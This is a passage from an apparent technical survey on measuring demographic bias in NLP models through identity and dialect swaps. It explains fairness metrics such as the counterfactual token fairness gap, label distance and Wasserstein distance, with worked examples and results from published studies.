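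The models also tended to be less biased in English than in the other languages. This is hard to interpret for race, because the English set compares two kinds of names, while the German set usually compares a named minority with an ordinary pronoun. The gender pairs are more alike across languages, and on those pairs the models often scored men lower than women.

### Nationality in generated text

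In *Nationality Bias in Text Generation*, Venkit, Gautam and colleagues (2023) swapped nationalities in a writing task. They had GPT-2, a 2019 model, continue "The ... people are" 100 times for each of 193 nationalities, and also generated 100 texts with no nationality. They scored the texts with VADER, which uses a word list to rate sentiment from −1 to 1. VADER scored every prompt exactly 0, so the nationality words alone could not cause a difference in scores.

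The texts about French people had the highest average score, 0.375, and those about South Sudanese people had the lowest, −0.728. Frequent adjectives for South Sudan included "dead", "desperate" and "illegal". Countries with more internet users tended to get more positive texts, which Venkit and colleagues attribute to those countries' greater presence in the training data. The size of this effect is uncertain because they report an average of 0.495 for the countries with the most internet users, which is hard to reconcile with France's top score of 0.375.

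Later models rarely write such openly hostile text. *Quite Good, but Not Enough* (2024) finds that most of ChatGPT's texts about nationalities, in both Chinese and English, were positive and inoffensive. Differences between nationalities still appeared when experts and ChatGPT itself compared the texts in pairs, and these differences varied by language.

A sentiment score would probably also miss some forms of this bias. Rettberg and Wigers (2025), in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, had GPT-4o mini write 50 stories for each of 236 countries. The stories contained national symbols, but most had the same plot, in which the hero lives in or returns to a small town and solves a minor problem by reconnecting with tradition and organising a community event. Such stories could all receive similar positive scores while presenting every country in the same stereotyped way.

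### Dialect

Most of the identifiers above refer to the person a text is about, but dialect gives information about the person who wrote it. A toxicity model whose scores depend on dialect can penalise people for how they write, whatever the topic.

A dialect is harder to swap than a word because its features are spread across the whole sentence. The tester often has to rewrite the text, which can change its meaning. In African American English, "he be late" means that he is usually late. Rewriting this as "he is late" turns a habit into a single event and may turn a complaint into a neutral remark.

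A dialect swap can change a single feature at a time. Bhatt and colleagues ran their sentiment model on 266 sentences with 22 features of Indian English, each paired with a version without the feature. The use of "only" for emphasis, as in "I was there yesterday only", had the strongest negative effect, with a relative shift of −0.908. Naming the subject twice, as in "my father, he works for a solar company", had the strongest positive effect, at +0.457. Half of the features shifted the score by less than 0.03, and the results showed no overall trend for or against Indian English. Each feature had about 12 sentences, so one or two odd ones could have produced a large shift. The model may also have treated "only" as meaning "merely", its usual sense.

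Research on toxicity has mostly looked at African American English. The review *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes two studies from 2019. Sap and colleagues found that models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber found that classifiers trained on five datasets predicted abuse more often for such tweets. The training labels were part of the cause. According to the review, people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic.

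The problem persists in some models still in use. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) tested toxic-bert, a widely used toxicity classifier. On average, it gave African American English 1.8 times the toxicity score and 8.8 times the "identity hate" score of standard American English. The second ratio could reflect a small absolute difference, because a ratio can be large even when both scores are close to zero.

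Testing whether dialect itself causes such gaps requires pairs with the same message. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) used 2,019 tweets in African American English that crowdworkers had rewritten in standard English. Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, including politeness and aggression. The models rated the original tweets as less polite, less intelligent and more aggressive than the standard versions.

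The gap grew when the models received both versions side by side, as they might when ranking applicants or prioritising posts for moderation. It also grew when the prompt named the dialects. Vedula and colleagues found the opposite for social groups, where naming the group reduced the bias. The results may differ because the tasks did. Vedula's models could answer "don't know", while Kondapally's had to give a rating.

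In these pairs, every standard version is a rewrite of someone else's tweet, so it may also have fewer abbreviations and spelling errors. This weakness is common in dialect tests and could account for some of the gap. Rewriting informal tweets by speakers of standard English in the same way would show how much of the gap comes from tidier text.

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reduces the risk of faulty translations by keeping only examples that people judged natural and that produced stable model predictions. Six open-weight models still favored standard English when continuing texts written in African American English. Grammar mattered more than vocabulary, and constructions such as "ain't nobody" triggered the strongest bias.

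Some of this preference may come from the reward models that developers often use to train chatbots. A reward model scores possible replies, and the chatbot learns to produce the higher-scoring ones. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested reward models on paired texts in African American and mainstream English. The models often gave the African American English versions lower scores, and they matched human preferences 4% less accurately on those texts.

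### When a place name carries real information

The name of a place can change what readers infer from a sentence. "My brother is moving to Lyon" is ordinary news, but if the destination is a city under bombardment, most readers would expect the writer to be worried. That is a reason for a model to score the two sentences differently if it estimates how the writer feels, but not if it rates only the wording. The sentences are therefore an asymmetric pair for the first task and an ordinary swapped pair for the second.

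The same question applies to GPT-2's texts about South Sudan, because the country was in a civil war when OpenAI collected the training data. Venkit and colleagues acknowledge that the data captured unstable countries only as they were in that period, so a model can keep describing a country as it was during a war that has since ended. They also scored 50 news articles for each nationality, which averaged 0.501 for France and 0.169 for South Sudan, a gap of 0.33. The gap in GPT-2's texts was 1.10, more than three times as large.

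This suggests that GPT-2 exaggerated the difference, but news is an imperfect reference. The articles for the United Kingdom averaged only 0.102, below those for South Sudan, so a lower score does not mean that life in a country is worse. The articles could be from a country or about it, and 50 may be too few for a reliable average.

A tester can avoid part of the problem by choosing sentences in which the place should not matter. For example, "Gujarati people love food" is just as positive if "Gujarati" is replaced with the name for people from a region at war. Vedula and colleagues similarly dropped questions that their cues could help to answer. If the cue for old age was about walking, for instance, they would not ask who walks faster.

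In other tasks, the demographic detail can be relevant to the answer. For most of the models that Nair and colleagues tested, advice about pay differed most between urban and rural people. Wages and living costs vary by place, so some of that gap could be reasonable. Caste is also linked to pay in India, even among people with the same education and experience. A model that lowers its salary estimate for a Dalit graduate might predict the eventual offer more accurately, but the graduate might then ask for less.

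## Measuring change when the model judges a text

A toxicity model gives a text a score, and a website usually turns that score into a decision with a threshold, for example by hiding every comment above 0.5. Swapping an identifier can change the score, and sometimes the decision too. Researchers have proposed many ways to measure the change, and these can give widely different results for the same model.

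The scores Garg and colleagues published for "Some people are ..." are enough to compare the main measures. The last column gives each score's average distance from the other four.

| Identifier | Toxicity score | Average difference from the others |
|---|---|---|
| gay | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| Muslim | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Jewish | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Christian | 0.04 | 0.41 |
| straight | 0.02 | 0.42 |

### Changes in the score

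The last column is Garg and colleagues' own measure, the counterfactual token fairness gap. For a text *x* with a set of swapped versions $\Phi(x)$, it is

$$\text{gap}(x) = \frac{1}{|\Phi(x)|} \sum_{x' \in \Phi(x)} |f(x) - f(x')|,$$

where *f* is the model's score. For "Some people are gay" the four differences are 0.52, 0.70, 0.94 and 0.96, which average 0.78. The gap for a dataset is the average over all texts that have a swapped version.

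The gap compares a text with its alternatives, so it doesn't show which group the model treats badly. "Some people are straight" has a gap of 0.42 even though its score is about right. The sentence about Jews has a smaller gap than the one about Christians, although the model rates it seven times as toxic, because a score in the middle is never very far from the others. A dataset's gap therefore depends on which identifiers are common in it. The gap also ignores direction, so swapping the scores for "gay" and "straight" would leave the average over the five sentences unchanged.

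A model can have a gap of zero and still be wrong. Garg and colleagues also trained a model that received the same placeholder in place of every identity term on their training list. It gave the sentences with "gay", "straight", "Jewish" and "Muslim" the same score, 0.61, so a website with a threshold of 0.5 would hide all four.

On comments from an internet forum, the original model had an average gap of 0.14 for harmless comments and 0.24 for toxic ones. On artificial sentences built from templates, the harmless ones had the larger gap, at 0.18 compared with 0.06 for toxic ones. The toxic templates contain an insult that makes the sentence toxic whoever it describes, but a real comment may be toxic only because of the group it attacks, so a large gap may be correct. Garg and colleagues therefore reported the two kinds of comment separately and concentrated on the harmless ones. They used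 only comments of up to ten words or word fragments, because swaps in short texts are more likely to make sense, so the gap in longer comments could be quite different.

In *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019) proposed three other measures of score changes. The measures use a set of texts *X* and a list of names *N*, where $x_n$ is the text *x* with the name *n* inserted.

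$$\text{ScoreSens}(n) = \operatorname*{mean}_{x \in X}\,[f(x_n) - f(x)]$$

$$\text{ScoreDev} = \operatorname*{mean}_{x \in X}\,\big[\operatorname*{sd}_{n \in N} f(x_n)\big]$$

$$\text{ScoreRange} = \operatorname*{mean}_{x \in X}\,\big[\max_{n \in N} f(x_n) - \min_{n \in N} f(x_n)\big]$$

Score sensitivity is calculated separately for each name and keeps the sign of the score change. If "Some people are straight" is the original text, the sensitivity is +0.96 for "gay" and +0.02 for "Christian". But opposite changes cancel out. A name that raises the score of half the texts by 0.3 and lowers the other half by 0.3 has a sensitivity of zero, although it affects every text.

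Score deviation is the standard deviation of the scores across names, and score range is the difference between the highest and lowest scores. For the five sentences above, they are 0.35 and 0.96. Neither measure shows the direction of a change or which group scored highest. The range depends on only two of the scores, and adding names can widen it but never narrow it, so ranges from lists of different lengths aren't comparable.

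Prabhakaran and colleagues tried these measures on 1,000 comments from each of four sources: Facebook posts by politicians, Facebook posts by other public figures, Reddit, and the fitness forum Fitocracy. Every comment contained a pronoun such as "he" or "she", which they replaced with the names of controversial public figures. One model scored the comments for toxicity from 0 to 1, and another scored their sentiment from −1 to 1.

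| Measure | Politicians' Facebook posts | Public figures' Facebook posts | Reddit | Fitocracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity range | 0.107 | 0.118 | 0.107 | 0.103 |
| Toxicity deviation | 0.022 | 0.025 | 0.022 | 0.022 |
| Sentiment range | 0.360 | 0.420 | 0.376 | 0.364 |
| Sentiment deviation | 0.070 | 0.083 | 0.072 | 0.071 |

Prabhakaran and colleagues conclude that the sentiment model is much more sensitive to names than the toxicity model, but its scale is also twice as wide. Halving its ranges to correct for this gives 0.18 to 0.21, which is less than twice the range for toxicity.

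On the Reddit comments, some names raised the toxicity score by more than 0.03 on average, and others lowered it by almost 0.02. Names of politicians and actors tended to be associated with higher toxicity than those of musicians and athletes. The two models also ranked some names differently. "I hate Rihanna" had a lower toxicity score than "I hate Justin Timberlake" (0.69 against 0.90) but a more negative sentiment score (−0.60 against −0.30). All these names belong to individuals, so the experiment shows that the scores depend on the name, but not that the models disadvantage a particular group.

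Toxicity scores changed less for comments that already scored high, with a correlation of −0.48, which fits Garg and colleagues' result for toxic templates. Averaging over mostly abusive comments can therefore make a model look more stable than it is on ordinary conversation.

### Changes in the label

The flip rate is the share of swapped pairs in which the label changes. If *P* is the set of pairs and *y* is the label, then

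$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{\text{number of pairs in } P \text{ with } y(x) \neq y(x')}{|P|}.$$

The five sentences form ten pairs. At a threshold of 0.5, the model flags only "Some people are gay", so the label flips in four of the ten pairs. At 0.4, it also flags the sentence about Muslims, and the label flips in six pairs. At 0.99, it flags nothing and the flip rate is zero, although the model's scores haven't changed.

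The flip rate also doesn't measure the size of a change. Scores of 0.49 and 0.51 count as a flip at a threshold of 0.5, while the scores for "Muslim" (0.46) and "Christian" (0.04) don't. Some researchers report the complement instead. *Automatic Counterfactual Augmentation for Robust Text Classification Based on Word-Group Search* (2023), for example, uses a "perturbation consistency rate", the share of predictions that stay the same after swaps such as "She is a good girl" to "He is a good boy".

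The result depends on which texts the tester counts. The evaluation platform *Dynaboard* (2021) changes names in existing test sets but leaves any name that isn't on its list. The model's prediction can't flip when the text stays the same, so counting unchanged texts as pairs would make the model look fairer than it is.

Kardkovács and colleagues combine the two approaches. A model fails one of their test cases if the label changes or the scores differ by more than 0.2. They mention earlier work that set the limit at 0.05. The scores for "Muslim" and "Jewish" differ by 0.18, so that pair would pass with a limit of 0.2 but fail with 0.05.

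Prabhakaran and colleagues measure label changes differently. Let *A* be the set of texts that the model flags before the swap, and $B_n$ the set it flags after the name *n* goes in. The label distance is

$$\text{LabelDist} = \operatorname*{mean}_{n \in N}\left[1 - \frac{|A \cap B_n|}{|A \cup B_n|}\right].$$

The label distance is 0 if the model flags exactly the same texts before and after the swap, and 1 if the two sets have no texts in common. Texts that the model never flags don't count. Suppose a model flags 50 of 1,000 comments before a swap and 50 after it, and 40 comments are in both sets. Twenty comments have changed their label, so the flip rate is 2%, while the label distance is 1 − 40/60, or 0.33.

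In their experiment, the label distance for toxicity was between 0.10 and 0.40, depending on the threshold. Prabhakaran and colleagues take this to mean that roughly 10% to 40% of the comments labelled toxic could change label. The share of all comments that changed would be much smaller if most comments were harmless. The label distance was also high at high thresholds, even though very toxic comments had the most stable scores. One likely reason is that the model flags few comments at such thresholds, so a few changes have a large effect.

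### Changes that count as errors

None of the measures so far uses the correct label. The gap in false positive rates does. For a group *g*, the false positive rate is the share of harmless texts mentioning the group that the model wrongly flags:

$$\text{FPR}_g = \frac{\text{harmless texts about } g \text{ that the model flags}}{\text{all harmless texts about } g}.$$

The gap between two groups is the difference between their rates. At a threshold of 0.5, the rate in the example is 100% for "gay" and 0% for the other four identifiers. In Garg and colleagues' original model, the average gap between two identity terms on the forum comments was 8.4 percentage points, and the average gap in the share of toxic comments the model flagged was 8.2 points.

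Comparing false positive rates between groups doesn't require swapped pairs, but it does require correct labels and enough harmless texts about each group. It doesn't count missed abuse, so a model could have equal false positive rates for two groups while missing most of the hatred aimed at one of them. A gap can also come from differences in the texts, such as when a test set contains reclaimed slurs for only some groups.

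Wang and Song remove that last problem by counting errors on swapped texts. If $E_g$ is the share of templates that the model gets wrong when they mention group *g*, the group's excess error is

$$\text{excess}(g) = E_g - \operatorname*{mean}_{h \neq g} E_h,$$

where *h* runs over the other groups. They calculate it separately for hateful and harmless templates, so that missed abuse and false alarms can't offset each other. The result is relative to the other groups. In the five-sentence example, "gay" has an excess of 100 points, and each of the others has −25 points simply because the model got "gay" wrong. A model that makes the same mistakes for every group has an excess of zero throughout.

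### Choosing between the measures

Researchers have invented many more measures, but most share a few basic forms. *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP* (Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah, 2021) reviewed 146 papers on bias and sorted 22 measures into three families.

A pairwise measure compares every group with every other group and averages the differences. It is suited to measuring how far groups differ from one another. For the five sentences, the average difference over the ten pairs is 0.47.

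A background measure compares each group with a reference, such as the original text, a privileged group or the whole dataset. Examples include Garg and colleagues' gap, score sensitivity and the usual gaps in false positive rates. The choice of reference can change the result greatly, from 0.78 when the original text uses "gay" to 0.42 when it uses "straight".

A multi-group measure, such as the deviation or the range, combines all the groups' scores in a single calculation. It can show that the identifier affects the scores, but not which groups it affects.

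Within each family, a tester must choose whether to compare scores, labels or errors. In the survey, all the measures for swapped texts used scores, and 13 of the 16 group fairness measures used predicted labels. Czarnowska and colleagues recommend using at least one score-based and one label-based measure, because scores can reveal a difference that changes no labels, and labels show whether the difference affects a decision. Label distance was one of four measures that didn't fit their scheme.

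They then compared the measures on sentiment models based on RoBERTa, using 60 templates for each of seven attributes, such as religion and disability. One of these models tended to miss positive sentiment in sentences about the group "cis" (people who aren't transgender). Its false negative rate for this group differed clearly from its overall rate, but its false positive rate showed no bias, so a tester who looked only at false positives would have missed the problem.

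Czarnowska and colleagues also criticise a popular measure that adds up the differences between each group's false positive rate and the overall rate. In the five-sentence example, the overall rate is 20%, so the sum is 0.8 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.6. The largest possible difference between two rates is 1, and adding more groups can push the sum even higher. Dividing by the number of groups gives 0.32, but in an average, one badly treated group among many barely affects the result. They therefore advise researchers to publish a result for each group. Tests of statistical significance don't measure how large a gap is, and even a tiny gap can be significant.

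### How measures disagreed in a test of disability bias

Venkit, Srinath and Wilson (2023), in *Automated Ableism*, used the measures of Prabhakaran and colleagues to test four sentiment tools and two versions of the toxicity classifier Toxic-BERT. They filled ten templates, such as "I have a ... friend", with everyday terms for disabled people ("deaf", "blind"), clinical terms ("hearing loss", "depression"), terms for people without disabilities, and common adjectives ("new", "big"). They compared the scores with those of sentences without such terms.

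| Tool | Score shift: everyday terms | Score shift: clinical terms | Score shift: common adjectives | Label distance: everyday terms | Label distance: clinical terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VADER (sentiment) | −0.05 | −0.25 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| TextBlob (sentiment) | −0.21 | 0.00 | −0.04 | 0.72 | 0.00 |
| Google Cloud (sentiment) | −0.02 | −0.04 | −0.05 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| DistilBERT (sentiment) | −0.15 | −0.13 | −0.05 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
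| Toxic-BERT, original | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Toxic-BERT, "unbiased" | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

Venkit and colleagues conclude that all six tools are significantly biased against disabled people. The evidence is strong for VADER and TextBlob, though for different terms. TextBlob scored "My neighbour is a tall person" at 0 and the same sentence with "blind" in place of "tall" at −0.50. VADER's scores shifted more with the clinical terms, probably because it rates text with a word list, and words such as "loss" are negative in most other contexts.

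The evidence is weaker for Google's tool. Disability terms lowered its score by 0.02 to 0.04, but common adjectives lowered it by 0.05, so the drop may come from adding any word.

Clinical terms raised the original Toxic-BERT's toxicity score by only 0.01 on average, but the label distance was 0.93. The templates contain little toxic language, so the model probably flagged very few sentences, and a few label changes were enough to replace nearly the whole flagged set. A reader who saw only the label distance might wrongly think that 93% of the sentences had become toxic.

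The result also depended on the texts. In 4,201 sentences based on Reddit and Twitter posts about disability, the original Toxic-BERT gave an average score of 0.48 with the everyday terms and 0.08 with terms for people without disabilities. This 0.40 gap is several times the shift in the templates. The everyday terms include "mentally handicapped", which many people now find offensive, so part of the gap may come from the wording rather than the disability.

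### Accuracy across all versions

Another approach is to give a model credit for an answer only if it gets every version of the text right. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a benchmark known as HELM, did this for 30 language models. It replaced words and names in existing test questions to change the race or gender of the people mentioned, or to turn standard American English into African American English. The fairness score is the worst-case accuracy,

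$$\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\,\min_{x'}\,\mathbf{1}[\hat{y}(x') = y(x)],$$

where $x'$ runs over the versions of *x*, $\hat{y}$ is the model's answer, and *y* is the correct one. The term in the sum is 1 if the model is right on every version and 0 if it is wrong on any of them.

This score can't be higher than the model's accuracy on any single version, so a weak model gets a low fairness score even if it makes exactly the same mistakes for every group. Seeing the effect of the swaps requires comparing the score with ordinary accuracy. HELM found a strong correlation between accuracy and fairness, and attributes it partly to how it measured fairness. Similarly, Wang and Song found that in published sets of edited pairs, the share of pairs with both answers right was within 0.008 of the product of the two accuracies, so it added little to ordinary accuracy.

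On film reviews from IMDB, the swaps lowered the accuracy of many models only marginally. The models did much worse at detecting toxicity in Civil Comments. OPT-175B, one of the more accurate models across the whole benchmark, was right 50.1% of the time, no better than chance.

HELM also tested harmless edits, such as typos and changes in capitalisation. These edits reduced the accuracy of OPT-175B, a model now long out of date, from 51.3% to 8.8% on comments mentioning Black people and from 50.8% to 24.3% on comments mentioning white people. The model's labels were so unstable that an identity swap alone would have shown little about bias.

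A swapped text keeps the topics and style of the original, so "Holistic Evaluation of Language Models" (HELM) also compares accuracy on unedited texts from or about different groups.

### Current models as judges

Recent tests still find gaps, although the models that Wang and Song tested in September 2026 rarely flagged harmless text just because of the group it mentioned. The four models, DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash, had an average accuracy above 95% on hateful and harmless texts. But Hy4 missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups. The difference was 4.4 points for DeepSeek and 1.6 for GLM. Hy4 also missed hateful statements about immigrants more often, by 2.9 points. A 2021 study with the same set of test sentences had already found that classifiers based on BERT made about twice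 as many errors on abuse of women as on abuse of other groups.

The models' explanations suggest why their labels differed. For 22 of the 30 templates in which Hy4 missed abuse of women, it called the statement personal dislike or denied that it targeted a group, but called the same words about another group an attack on that group. These explanations may not reflect how the model reached its answer, but moderators would see them and might rely on them.

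Wang and Song then added to the prompt a definition of hate speech that listed sex as a protected characteristic. Hy4's excess for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points and DeepSeek's fell from 4.4 to 2.6, but both changes were small enough to be due to chance. The definition didn't mention immigrants, and Hy4's excess for them rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. In some of these cases, Hy4's responses stated that the definition didn't include immigrants.

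Sending uncertain cases to a website's human moderators probably wouldn't close the gap, because the models' stated confidence in their errors didn't differ systematically between groups. MiniMax's stated confidence was at least 90% for 84% of its errors.

The finding that false alarms are rare is less certain than the finding about missed abuse, because the test had 325 hateful templates but only 96 harmless ones. GLM's 3.6-point excess of false alarms for Black people could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 7.8 points. The results also may not apply to models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, because all four models tested come from Chinese companies.

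A 2025 audit by Hartmann and colleagues found that commercial moderation services flagged too much harmless content related to LGBTQIA+ people and missed too much veiled hate speech against them. A measure that only counts how much content a service flags for each group could fail to show this, because flagging harmless content raises the count and missing hate speech lowers it. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than those of Google, Microsoft and Jigsaw.

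For sentiment, the newest evidence covers only small language models. Kardkovács and colleagues tested Phi-3 mini, Mistral 7B and a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 alongside 14 ordinary sentiment classifiers. The language models reacted less to disability than the classifiers did, failing 2.8% to 10.4% of the test cases compared with an average of 20.5%. On sexual orientation, they failed 9.6% to 21.8%, and two of the three did worse than the classifiers' average of 17.2%.

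These percentages are hard to compare across kinds of bias. A test case fails if any two of its versions get different results. A case with five nationalities has ten pairs that could differ, while a case with "he" and "she" has one. The results also depend on how the sentence is worded. Some models treated "he" and "she" equally in a sentence that began "He immersed himself in coding" but not in one that began "Immersed in coding, he effortlessly created".

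Current models can also be harsher towards the more privileged group. *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026) kept jokes the same and swapped the identities of the teller and the listener. Models rated jokes up to 1.5 points more harmful on a five-point scale when a member of a privileged group told them. Many people would agree that who tells a joke can affect how much harm it does, so this gap isn't necessarily an error. An unsigned measure would show the size of the gap but not which group the models treated more harshly.

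## Measuring change when the model writes the text

In a judging task, a tester can subtract one text's score from the other's. A writing task has no single score to subtract, because language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same prompt produces a different text each time. Two prompts that differ only in the identifier would therefore produce different texts even if the model ignored the identifier. The tester has to collect many texts from each prompt and compare the two sets.

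### From one prompt to many scores

In *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) take the opening of a sentence, such as "My friend from ... told me that", and fill the blank with each country on a list. The model continues each version 1,000 times, and a sentiment classifier rates every continuation from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). The tester then measures how far one country's set of 1,000 scores differs from another's. With ten openings and ten countries, the test requires 100,000 continuations per model.

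A small sample of outputs can miss a bias. In *Exposing the Unsaid*, Pelossi, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026) point out that a single output is one of many the model could produce, and that biased associations often appear in the less likely ones. Their tool, TreeTracer, takes an opening such as "She decided to work as", replaces "She" with each name on a list, and merges hundreds of continuations into a branching diagram of words and their probabilities. A user can compare the diagrams for two groups and see where the sentences begin to differ, which a sentiment score can't show. To keep the diagram readable, the tool leaves out the rarest sentence structures.

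### The average gap over all thresholds

The simplest comparison is between the average scores, but two groups can have the same average and very different texts. Suppose a model writes four continuations for each of two countries, and the scorer rates them as follows:

- Country A: 0.4, 0.4, 0.6, 0.6
- Country B: 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9

The texts about each country have an average sentiment score of 0.5. But the texts about country A are all neutral, while half of those about country B are very negative and half are very positive.

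To detect such differences, Huang and colleagues begin with a threshold *τ* and count the share of texts that score above it. If *S* is the score of a text written from the original prompt and *S′* the score of one written from the swapped prompt, the gap at that threshold is $|P(S > \tau) - P(S' > \tau)|$. A tester often doesn't know which threshold a future user will choose, so they average the gap over all thresholds from 0 to 1:

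$$W_1 = \int_0^1 |P(S > \tau) - P(S' > \tau)|\, d\tau.$$

For the two countries, the calculation has five parts.

| Threshold | Share of A's texts above it | Share of B's texts above it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 0.1 to 0.4 | 100% | 50% | 0.5 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 0% | 50% | 0.5 |
| 0.9 to 1 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The gap is 0.5 over two stretches that are each 0.3 wide, so the result is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.3.

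This quantity, the Wasserstein-1 distance, is also the smallest average distance that the scores in one set must move to match the other set. If both sets are the same size, a tester can sort each one and average the differences between scores of the same rank. Here, each of country A's four scores has to move by 0.3.

The average of a score between 0 and 1 equals the integral of $P(S > \tau)$ over all thresholds. The difference between two averages is therefore the same integral without the absolute value inside it:

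$$|E[S] - E[S']| = \left|\int_0^1 \big(P(S > \tau) - P(S' > \tau)\big)\, d\tau\right| \leq W_1.$$

In the example, country A has the larger share at low thresholds and country B at high ones, so the differences cancel out in the averages but not in the Wasserstein distance. The two measures agree when one group's share is at least as high as the other's at every threshold.

LangFair, a free toolkit for fairness tests, offers this measure and a simpler one. Bouchard (2024), in *An Actionable Framework for Assessing Bias and Fairness*, calls the Wasserstein distance "strict" sentiment parity and adds a "weak" version that uses only one threshold:

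$$\text{weak parity gap} = |P(S > \tau) - P(S' > \tau)|.$$

For the two countries, the weak gap is 0 at a threshold of 0.5 and 0.5 at a threshold of 0.7. The weak gap is easy to interpret if a system uses a fixed threshold, but otherwise its value depends on an arbitrary choice of threshold.

Neither measure shows which group gets the more positive texts. The Wasserstein distance is also almost never exactly zero, because random differences between samples can't cancel out. For scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, two sets of 1,000 texts from the same prompt would typically differ by about 0.014, and two sets of 50 by about 0.06.

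It also matters when the tester combines the prompts. Huang and colleagues calculate the distance separately for each opening and pair of identifiers, then average the results. For *M* openings and a set of identifiers $\mathcal{A}$, this is

$$\frac{2}{M|\mathcal{A}|(|\mathcal{A}|-1)} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \sum_{\{a,a'\}} W_1(P_{m,a}, P_{m,a'}),$$

where $P_{m,a}$ is the distribution of scores for opening *m* with identifier *a*, and the inner sum covers each pair once. They also report a group measure, which combines all of a group's texts and compares their scores with those of the whole test set.

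Bouchard's formulas combine the responses to all prompts before comparing them. If a model writes more positively about women in half of the prompts and about men in the other half, the combined distributions could be identical.

This may partly explain the small gaps in Bouchard's experiment, which swapped gender words in prompts for two now-old models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. The strict gap was between 0.001 and 0.014, although many individual pairs of responses differed greatly in sentiment. Some of those differences would also occur between two responses to the same prompt.

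Content filters also reduced the data, because Bouchard dropped a pair whenever a filter blocked either response. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, this left 4,501 of the 7,275 possible pairs on the prompts most likely to provoke toxic text. If the filter blocked one gender's version more often, the sentiment measures would not show it.

### Sentiment gaps in early language models

Huang and colleagues tested the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 and two models of similar design they had trained, one on Wikipedia and one on news articles. They swapped in ten countries, 29 occupations and 34 first names. GPT-2 continued "My friend is a baker, and we" more positively than the same opening with "an accountant", with a Wasserstein distance of 0.13. In most comparisons, GPT-2 had larger gaps than the other two models, possibly because it was trained on web pages.

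The results for countries exaggerate the typical gap because Huang and colleagues first tried a long list of countries and kept those whose generated texts were most positive or most negative. The final ten include Syria, Libya and Iraq as well as Denmark, Iceland and Finland. Pairs such as Syria and Denmark are arguably asymmetric.

To check the scorers, Huang and colleagues asked people to rate 100 of the generated sentences. The ratings correlated at 0.75 with Google's sentiment service, 0.79 with a BERT-based classifier, and 0.67 with a simple count of positive and negative words. The three scorers showed the same overall trends but gave gaps of different sizes, so a gap of 0.1 from one scorer isn't comparable with 0.1 from another.

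They then tried two kinds of extra training, and both reduced the gaps on all three scorers. One penalised the model when its internal representation of a text changed after a swap. The other penalised only the part of that change related to sentiment.

Human ratings supported the result for the sentiment method. The distance between texts fell from 0.333 to 0.056 for designers and accountants, and from 0.291 to 0.155 for Libya and Iceland. With only 50 texts per prompt, the remaining gap between the two occupations could be due to chance.

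The texts also became less relevant. When the news model was given prompts about occupations, the share of continuations close in meaning to the prompt fell from 17.9% to 8.4% under the strongest sentiment penalty. With a very strong penalty of the other kind, a model wrote almost the same text for "sheriff" and "designer", and the text had little to do with either job. A model whose output doesn't depend on the prompt has no sentiment gap, so a test also needs to measure relevance.

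### How often and how badly texts are toxic

An average works less well for toxicity than for sentiment. Most responses to ordinary prompts are harmless, and a single abusive one may matter more than the rest. Suppose a tester collects *m* responses to each of *N* prompts, and the scorer gives response *j* to prompt *i* a toxicity score $T_{ij}$ between 0 and 1. The toxic fraction is the share of all responses that reach a threshold, usually 0.5:

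$$\text{toxic fraction} = \frac{1}{Nm} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}[T_{ij} \geq 0.5].$$

Expected maximum toxicity takes the worst response to each prompt and averages those scores:

$$\text{expected maximum toxicity} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{1 \leq j \leq m} T_{ij}.$$

A related measure, toxicity probability, is the share of prompts with at least one toxic response. In a swap test, the tester calculates these figures for each version of the prompts and compares them.

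The choice of measure can greatly change the apparent size of a gap between groups. Suppose 1% of a model's responses about one group are toxic and 2% of those about another, with each response independent of the rest. The toxic fractions differ by one percentage point. With the usual 25 responses per prompt, however, the chance of at least one toxic response is 22% for the first group and 40% for the second. Generating more responses raises both this chance and the maximum toxicity score, so results on these two measures are comparable only if testers generated the same number.

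The measures can even differ on which result is worse. Bouchard gave two models 1,000 sentence openings from a set labelled "challenging" and collected 25 responses to each.

| Measure | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Gemini 1.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic fraction | 0.437 | 0.158 |
| Expected maximum toxicity | 0.547 | 0.588 |
| Toxicity probability | 0.578 | 0.734 |

In one experiment, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote toxic text far more often than Gemini, but Gemini did so at least once for more of the prompts. The same reversal could occur between two demographic groups, and a tester who reported only one measure would then get the direction of the bias wrong for some purposes.

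The choice of prompts can affect the result as much as the choice of measure. GPT-3.5 Turbo's toxic fraction was 0.006 on prompts with little toxicity and about 73 times as high on the challenging prompts.

### Sentiment and regard

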